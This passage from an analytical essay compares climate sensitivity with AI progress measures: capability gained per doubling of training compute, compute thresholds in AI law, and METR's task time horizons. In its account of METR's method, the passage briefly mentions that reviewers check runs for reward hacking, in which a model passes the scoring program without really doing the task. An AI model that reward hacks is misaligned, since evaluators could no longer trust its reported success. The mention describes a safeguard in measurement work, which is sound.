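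Curry used the anchoring article, a study of how scientists and policymakers cooperate, to criticise the IPCC. Curry cited it as one reason why the consensus had not changed since 1979, overlooking the change in 2007. Curry went further and called the concept of sensitivity an artefact of oversimplification, partly because it leaves out abrupt climate change.

*Just one number* (Pearce, 2013) recorded the reactions when the IPCC's September 2013 summary gave no best estimate of climate sensitivity. The journalist Marcel Crok accused the IPCC of "hiding good news from policy makers", assuming that an honest best estimate would have been lower than before. Andrew Montford, a sceptical blogger, called the omission "disreputable". Pearce wondered whether the IPCC should ever have published a best estimate. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had argued that politicians ask for a single number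 to shift responsibility to experts, and had quoted a Danish prime minister asking scientists for "fixed targets and certain figures" before the Copenhagen climate conference. Without a best estimate, politicians would have to decide for themselves how to act on a range.

One of Pearce's readers reasonably objected that the IPCC had always published a range alongside its best estimate, so dropping the estimate only removed information, including any indication of where in the range the truth probably lay. The geographer Mike Hulme welcomed the footnote for a different reason, arguing that open disagreement among scientists is as valuable to the public as consensus. Both can be right, because the IPCC could have published a central estimate from each line of evidence and explained why they differed, as it did in 2021.

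The dispute continued long after the report. In March 2014 the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British think tank that opposes much climate policy, published *Oversensitive*, in which Crok and Nicholas Lewis criticised the IPCC's treatment of sensitivity. Making Science Public's *What does climate sensitivity mean* (2014) called it the week's big news among climate bloggers. Curry then argued in the Wall Street Journal that a lower transient response and slower recent warming meant "less urgency" about phasing out emissions. According to Skeptical Science, a group of scientists and sceptics who had compared estimates of that response over dinner differed by only about 0.4 °C.

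Giving one number so much prominence made it a natural target for sceptics. Pearce points out that most of them accept the greenhouse effect, so they can argue for mild future warming by claiming that sensitivity is low. But the prominence also improved the debate in one respect, because people who disagreed about policy were at least disputing the size of a quantity that further research could measure.

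### Whether later evidence vindicated the range

Much of the conflict of 2013 has since gone away. Research on the pattern effect suggested that estimates from recent warming had been too low. In Carbon Brief's *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020), five members of Sherwood's team reported a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C after four years of work combining the evidence. A year later the IPCC settled on nearly the same range and restored its best estimate of 3 °C, the value Charney's group had called most probable in 1979.

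Defenders of the old consensus can therefore reply that the 1979 range was right. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* notes that this range rested on two early models, whereas later estimates draw on many kinds of evidence. The agreement between the early and later estimates counts strongly against the suspicion that scientists spent decades protecting a wrong number.

But the 1998 article did not claim that the number was wrong, and a range can turn out to be right even if it wasn't justified when scientists first gave it. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Carbon Brief that Charney's group had made its uncertainty range far too narrow. If so, a range that matched the evidence would have started much wider in 1979 and narrowed as research accumulated. The assessments hid that progress by keeping the same two numbers. In *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate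 Uncertainty*, Wagner and Zeckhauser describe the range as having "stalled" for more than 35 years, which is how it looks from the numbers alone.

Later agreement with the old figure also does not rule out that it influenced later estimates. Researchers who estimate sensitivity know what value their colleagues expect, and this could affect which starting assumptions and corrections they choose. The changes of 2007, 2013 and 2021 are evidence that the IPCC was willing to depart from the inherited range, but when the evidence conflicted in 2013, it returned to exactly the 1979 range.

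### Boundary objects that fared differently

Lahn describes climate sensitivity as a "boundary object". The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer introduced this term in 1989 for something that different groups can use together without agreeing on its exact meaning. The groups share a loose meaning, and each has a more precise one of its own. Climate scientists treat sensitivity as an open problem to study and refine, while policymakers treat it more like a known fact on which to base plans. Each group can use it by its own standards, so scientists can influence policy while still regarding science and policy as separate.

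Other climate numbers have played a similar part with different results. In the late 1980s some governments, especially that of the United States, wanted an agreement that covered all greenhouse gases and not only carbon dioxide. They needed a way to compare gases, and the IPCC's first report offered global warming potentials. If F(t) is the forcing t years after the release of one kilogram of a gas, and H is the number of years over which scientists add it up, then

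GWP = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ F_CO₂(t) dt

Physics determines the two curves but not the time horizon, H. Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide at first, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. In the IPCC's 2021 report, methane's global warming potential is about 80 over 20 years and just under 30 over 100 years. Neither figure is more correct, because the choice between them depends on how much people care about warming soon compared with warming later.

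In 1990 the IPCC published global warming potentials for three time spans and offered them as "candidates for discussion". Policymakers quickly adopted the metric as if it were an unambiguous fact. Countries now use it to add up their emissions, and carbon markets use it to set how many credits a tonne of another gas is worth. Traders need an exact figure, so a value judgement about which time span to use is now built into the exchange rate between gases. Global warming potentials have probably affected more individual transactions than climate sensitivity has, and this was possible only because users stopped treating the time span as an open question.

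The IPCC's 2007 report included the "Bali Box", which set out the emissions cuts that developed countries as a group would need to make to keep warming below 2 °C. Negotiators took up the numbers at that year's climate conference in Bali, and at first a fairly broad coalition accepted them as a common basis for sharing out the effort. When the scientists behind the box later published figures for developing countries too, some governments and researchers objected that the calculation was unfair. Lahn, who studied the case with Göran Sundqvist, concludes that the box failed as a boundary object once people could see how far its science depended on policy choices.

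The contrast helps to explain why climate sensitivity lasted. Climate sensitivity doesn't determine any country's share of emissions cuts or set a price. Scientists still had to decide which feedbacks to count, but no government gained or lost money by that decision. A headline parameter is safer from political attack if nobody's obligations follow directly from it, but for the same reason it leaves governments with more to decide.

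### What the number did for climate policy

When governments signed the climate convention in 1992, they agreed to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They did not give the level. Climate sensitivity connects a concentration to a temperature, so in principle it could have filled the gap. Suppose that each doubling adds the same eventual warming and that carbon dioxide, which stood at about 280 parts per million before industrialisation, is the only gas that changes. The concentration that eventually leads to 2 °C of warming is then

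C = 280 × 2^(2/ECS)

| Sensitivity | Concentration that eventually gives 2 °C |
|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | about 710 parts per million |
| 3 °C | about 440 parts per million |
| 4.5 °C | about 380 parts per million |

Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed 380 parts per million around 2006, and 710 is about two and a half times the pre-industrial level. Governments could not use a sensitivity range as wide as Charney's to decide which concentration to aim for.

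They chose a limit in degrees instead. The European Union adopted 2 °C in 1996 and promoted it until the parties to the convention formally accepted it in 2010. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added an ambition of 1.5 °C. The IPCC never endorsed any of these limits as the point where danger begins. European governments nevertheless regarded 2 °C as a product of science, while the scientific literature usually treats it as a political choice. Even developing countries and activists who thought 2 °C unsafe came to argue in terms of temperature targets, asking for 1 or 1.5 °C.

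Lahn thinks climate sensitivity partly informed the choice to set the target in degrees, because it already summarised the climate in terms of temperature rise. This is plausible, and it would be a considerable influence. But governments might well have chosen degrees without it, since global average temperature was also familiar from thermometer records and the public already understood global warming as a rise in temperature. The value of climate sensitivity also gave no reason to choose 2 °C over 1.5 or 3 °C.

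A temperature limit makes it more important to calculate how much carbon can be emitted, and that calculation uses warming per tonne of carbon. At the IPCC's central value of 1.65 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, carbon dioxide alone would cause 2 °C of warming after total emissions of about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon. Governments can work out a carbon budget without climate sensitivity, the most famous parameter in climate science, although some of the feedbacks that affect it also affect warming per tonne.

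Sensitivity is more useful in estimating what climate change will cost. Wagner and Zeckhauser point out that damage rises faster than temperature, so uncertainty about sensitivity increases the expected cost. If damage grew with the square of warming, for example, equal chances of 1.5 and 4.5 °C would mean 25% more expected damage than a certain 3 °C. *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity* (Romero-Wilcock and Wieners, 2026) studies how policy should respond by simulating policymakers who may or may not revise their policies when estimates of sensitivity change, and who plan for either the expected value or the worst case.

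None of this shows that climate sensitivity caused governments to act. Demeritt (2001), in *The Construction of Global Warming*, argues that science gave climate policy legitimacy but was not solely responsible for the speed of the political response. In 1988 North America had a severe heat wave and drought, and Hansen told Congress that global warming had almost certainly begun. Demeritt considers the weather arguably as influential as any formal scientific advice. The IPCC, the convention and the prominence of climate sensitivity all followed within a few years, and public concern may have driven all three.

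The scientific finding that mattered most to early policy was probably simpler than the range. Charney and colleagues stressed that no model predicted negligible warming and that they had found no overlooked process that could make it negligible. A government could decide to take the problem seriously on that basis, without knowing whether sensitivity was 2 or 4 °C. An assessment with a range of 1 to 6 °C would have supported much the same convention.

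Agreement among scientists also had mixed effects on political debate. Van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen studied twenty years of debates in the Dutch parliament, where members from across the political spectrum asked about scientific uncertainty. The government consistently answered that its policy followed the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. This helped sustain a broad consensus on climate policy for a long time, but it also made attacking the science the best way to attack the policy, so political conflict moved into research. In the United States, the same reports did not reduce political conflict at all. The study concerns the IPCC's reports as a whole, but climate sensitivity was among their most prominent findings and was attacked in the same way in 2013.

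The case that the number improved research is much stronger. Scientists would have studied clouds and oceans anyway, since, as the National Academies panel observed in 1982, predicting the response to carbon dioxide was almost the same problem as understanding natural changes in climate. But without the number, they would have had less reason to express their results in a common unit. The common unit made it easy to see that a low estimate from thermometer records contradicted a higher one from ice ages, which gave researchers a specific problem to solve. Much of what they learned about the pattern effect came from trying to solve it.

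## How much capability a doubling of compute buys

AI's closest equivalent to equilibrium climate sensitivity is the gain in capability from doubling the compute used to train a model. Both measure how much an output changes when an input doubles.

Economists usually express such a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in an input. If Y is capability and C is compute, the elasticity is

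ε = d ln Y / d ln C

With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, 1% more compute would raise capability by about 0.5%. The formula works only for a measure of capability with a true zero, because percentages depend on where the scale starts. A rise from 5 to 10 °C doubles the number of degrees but does not make the air twice as hot.

### Scaling laws

Researchers first measured AI's response to compute precisely with a quantity that does have a true zero. Language models learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, and their "loss" measures how badly they predict it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power of training compute:

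L ∝ C^(−0.05)

The elasticity of loss with respect to compute is −0.05, so each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text, and that smaller models trained on more text reached a lower loss for the same compute. Developers could use these scaling laws to predict a large model's loss before training it.

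Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but they don't show how much loss separates a model that can repair a program from one that cannot. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Loss also doesn't reflect much of the improvement from newer training methods. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt problems and strengthen whatever led to success, which can make it much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

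### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Measuring capability itself over several years means combining many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that each model m has a single capability Y, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is then

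score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_b(Y_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145 points. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper ARC-AGI.

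Software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula fits the recorded scores as closely as possible. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It didn't use release dates or compute data, so any relationship found between the index and compute was not assumed in advance.

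The benchmark scores do not determine the scale of the index. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, giving 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. In the 2025 paper, the same two models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. A 6-point improvement on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 4.6% rise on the current scale but about 14% on the older one, so a percentage elasticity of the index has no meaning.

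Points per doubling of compute is a better measure because subtracting one score from another cancels out the arbitrary zero. The unit is still arbitrary, so Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute slopes "meaningless" and recommends only comparing slopes with each other. A figure such as "6 points per doubling" therefore needs a reference, such as the distance between the two fixed models, where 6 points is 30% of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

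### Points per doubling

If the best score rises by G points a year while training compute grows by a factor of g, then

points per doubling = G / log₂ g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the index rises 14 points a year and training compute grows fivefold a year. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings, so the index rises about 6.0 points per doubling (14/2.32). Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual compute growth is four- to sixfold, which gives a range of 5.4 to 7.0 points per doubling.

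The estimate also depends on which compute one counts. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing only 2.5-fold a year. Measured against that growth, the same 14 points come to 10.6 points per doubling.

A larger problem is that compute was not the only thing improving. Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less compute. To allow for this, forecasters use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If algorithms become more efficient by a factor of a each year, then

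points per doubling of effective compute = G / log₂(g × a)

Estimates of *a* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all roughly three- or fourfold. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold.

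| Assumed yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 6.0 |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 3.6 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 30-fold | 2.9 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low end) | 80-fold | 2.2 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high end) | 300-fold | 1.7 |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The MIRI post tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Such models can benefit from distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, so their own training compute understates what it took to produce them. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models.

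*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how much the definition matters within a single dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. But the compute of the smallest model that reached a fixed, fairly low score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

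### Separating compute from everything else

Comparing models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes isolates the effect of compute more cleanly. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter version used about ten times as much compute as the 7-billion one, or 3.3 doublings. Epoch AI scores them at 113.6 and 98.4, a difference of 4.6 points per doubling. The same calculation for Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, gives only 2.4.

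These two values imply very different rates of algorithmic progress. At 4.6 points per doubling, compute growth accounts for about 10.6 of the 14 points gained each year, and algorithms need only have improved 1.7-fold a year to account for the rest. At 2.4, compute growth accounts for 5.6 points, and algorithms must have improved about 11-fold a year. Ho and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation with three Llama families. Their central estimates of yearly algorithmic progress were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range was from no improvement to fiftyfold. They did not know why Llama 3.1 gave such a different answer from the two earlier families.

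Developers increased training compute, improved their data and algorithms, and expanded reinforcement learning during the same years, so a trend line cannot show how much each contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and finds that this disagreement is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself.

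Compute and algorithms may not be separable in principle. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from published research left the total below 100-fold.

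Much of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of their extrapolated gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and the other was the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann's team found. If they are right, multiplying compute by a separate algorithmic factor is misleading, because that factor depends on compute. A slowdown in compute spending would then slow measured algorithmic progress too.

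### Whether the response is stable

The second premise of the argument for convergence requires a quantity that is both well defined and stable. The capability gained per doubling of compute changed sharply when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 a year among reasoning models. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the gain per doubling rose from 2.6 points to 6.0.

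GPT-5 is an extreme case. According to Epoch AI, its final training run used less compute than that of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. GPT-5 still scored 12 points higher. Including experiments, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which a measure based on training leaves out.

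*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 came without faster growth in compute, which suggests that capability depends less on compute than forecasters believed. It also predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. If so, 6.0 is a temporary value from a period when developers were exploiting a new method.

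Part of the jump could also come from the measuring scale. *General capability* points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. Separating the two with the index requires assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. *General capability* also concedes that index scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the broad ranking does not depend on the exact curve. But the curve does affect the size of the gaps between models, and therefore the number of points per doubling.

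Imprecision alone would not rule this candidate out. The range from 2.4 to 6.0 is proportionally narrower than the 1.5 to 4.5 °C that Charney's group published for climate sensitivity in 1979. But climate sensitivity is nearly constant, so evidence about it could accumulate for decades. In AI, each new training method can change the true value, and measurements on Llama 2 may be a poor guide to a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

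### Independent evidence

The third premise is somewhat better supported. Besides the frontier trend and the Llama comparisons, the evidence includes a regression by Mertens and colleagues that compares models while controlling for developer and release period. In that regression, a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 50% to about 69% on MMLU-Pro. If that benchmark's slope lies between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, this corresponds to roughly 1 to 3 points per doubling, which overlaps only the lower end of the Llama figures.

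These estimates are less independent of one another than climate estimates based on ice cores and satellites. All of them rely on benchmark scores, and none includes much evidence about how reasoning models respond to training compute. But AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, can rerun the system they study under controlled conditions. A developer could train a series of models at different scales using one method, publish the compute and the scores, and repeat the series whenever its methods changed. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, some of which presumably measured how capability responds to training compute. Independent estimation is therefore possible, but it depends on expensive experiments whose results companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

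### From capability to harm

An agreed value would help a government decide whether to limit compute, for example. Suppose that limits on chips or electricity reduced the growth of training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, which is one doubling fewer. If each doubling adds 6.0 points, the best score would then rise by 8 points a year instead of 14. If each adds 2.4 points, it would still rise by 11.6. Both estimates assume that algorithmic progress would continue unaffected.

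Most other decisions depend on what a model can do in a particular field, and a single score can hide that. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Epoch AI also publishes a separate index for cyber capabilities, which a regulator worried about hacking would reasonably look at first.

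The step from capability to real effects is also uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* lists it as one of two key uncertainties in forecasting when AI will automate AI research, along with how to measure algorithmic progress. Under the model's assumptions, raising the automated share of research tasks from 50% to 73% would take between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. Those figures concern work inside AI companies, where AI's effects are probably easiest to observe. Estimating harm also requires assumptions about who uses a model, what they want and which safeguards stop them.

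Climate sensitivity also gives an estimate of warming without estimating the damage, but people already knew what a degree of warming was and could study its effects on crops or sea level. An index point has no such meaning outside AI research. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as the drawback of combining many benchmarks without tying them to an external measure such as human working time.

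### Compute thresholds in law

The best argument for this candidate is that governments can measure and control compute. A developer must decide roughly how much to use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. The amount is also easy to estimate, because training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text.

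Two prominent laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By Epoch AI's estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the European threshold and five times the Californian one.

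Critics can point to much of the evidence above. If algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about one to two years, and new models that have it could then fall below both thresholds. Mertens and colleagues find that even among models released by the same developer at around the same time, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, and a ranking by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

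Defenders of a compute threshold can reply that it only has to identify which developers deserve scrutiny. It does this fairly well at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to their compute. But their data end in March 2025, and the best model in their final period was GPT-4.5, so the finding may not hold for reasoning models.

The European law also allows for the threshold misclassifying models in either direction. Developers above the threshold can argue that their model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, and California requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions in its law every year. Compute is a reasonable first filter if regulators use these provisions.

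How a compute threshold should change depends on its purpose. To keep covering every model above a given capability, legislators would have to lower it as algorithms improved, by a factor of three to six a year on the estimates above. To cover only the few developers with the largest training runs, they would have to raise it about fivefold a year. Neither calculation directly uses points per doubling, AI's closest counterpart to climate sensitivity, so even laws based on compute don't need an agreed value for it.

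## Task time horizon as the number already in use

METR's time horizon expresses AI capability in hours of work, which people outside AI research understand far better than index points. It usually refers to the length of task that an AI has an even chance of completing successfully. It is probably the best-known measure of AI progress outside the field, and some people already treat it as a headline number.

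### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR starts with tasks that a program can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person or an AI can attempt each task from its written instructions, without knowing about a wider project.

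METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Usually about four people attempt each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

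METR gives the AI the same instructions, plus software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without really doing the task. METR then records whether each run succeeded, regardless of how long the AI took.

For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to these successes and failures. If p is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes, then

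ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. To find the horizon for a success rate q, put q in place of p and solve for t:

t = 2^((α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β)

Suppose α is 4 and β is 0.8. At a success rate of 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(4/0.8) = 2⁵, or 32 minutes. At 80%, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^(2.61/0.8), or about 10 minutes. The same AI would have an 18% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 4% chance of completing an eight-hour one. If a new model had an α of 4.8 and the same β, the 50% horizon would double to 64 minutes.

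Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that this exponential trend fitted much better than either linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date.

### What the number does not mean

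Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, published a note for METR in January 2026 on the method's limitations. Kwa still believed in the core results but thought many people overstated how precise the results were and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an AI can work on its own. An AI that succeeds at such a task is usually several times faster than a person. A task also counts as long only if it can't be split into independent shorter tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

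On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, an AI tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AIs. When an AI attempted the same task several times, the results were unanimous in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if each attempt succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's curve. Success therefore depends heavily on something about the task other than its length. The horizon doesn't show what that is, though anyone deciding which work to delegate would want to know.

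People also can't safely hand over every task shorter than an AI's horizon. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could reach 99% at any length, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR publishes 80% horizons, but the two-parameter curve cannot fit an AI's high and middling success rates separately. Better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

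The figure also applies only to work like the tasks in the suite. When METR used the same method in other fields, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Even within software, METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do, because an employee who already knows the code would often be faster. An AI system with an eight-hour horizon is therefore still far from automating an eight-hour working day, which usually involves working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

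### From one hour to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues reported that the task time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. METR has since published higher estimates.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
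| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Growth in the time horizon was accelerating. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) introduced its larger task suite in January, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* emphasized that it was much shorter for models released since 2024. News articles that give the original doubling time as four months are describing the trend for these recent models.

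Meanwhile METR was running out of long tasks. It can reliably estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if its suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the newest models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it was 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The results had also become more sensitive to details of the analysis. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart,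 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published results from a harder suite, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

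The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The gap is probably because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, whereas it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

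The trend of March 2025 was clearly too slow as a forecast, although the comparisons below mix different suites. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The outcome was a working week, or around 40 hours, which is near the top of that range. The original trend, when extended, put a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. A one-month horizon is only about two doublings from 40 hours, which would take seven months at the recent rate and 14 at the old one.

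### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same vertical distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's formula assumes that the two steps are equally hard, because each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all AIs, and estimating its shape from how the 26 AIs performed.

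The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that could manage two-minute tasks in METR's suite needed little extra ability to manage half-hour ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. On tasks left out of the fitting, the curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures used.

The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimate falls outside METR's original confidence interval. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty barely rises over some stretch between a week and a month, the horizon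 could jump without much change in the AI. If it rises steeply there, real improvements in the AI might barely raise the horizon.

Their analysis also gives each AI an ability score, equivalent to α in METR's formula, which is not measured in units of time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly reproduce METR's chart, more closely than their own corrected time horizons do. The chart may therefore track ability quite well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The exponential trend also depends as much on the choice of unit as on the AI. Because the horizon is 2^(α/β), a steady rise in α is a straight line when plotted in ability points but an exponential curve when plotted in hours. Hours are more useful for thinking about work, but they are not a natural scale of intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no such scale,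 with steps of equal size, exists for AI.

### A firm slope and an uncertain level

The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis treats each one as exact, although it often comes from a few people or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried that uncertainty through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

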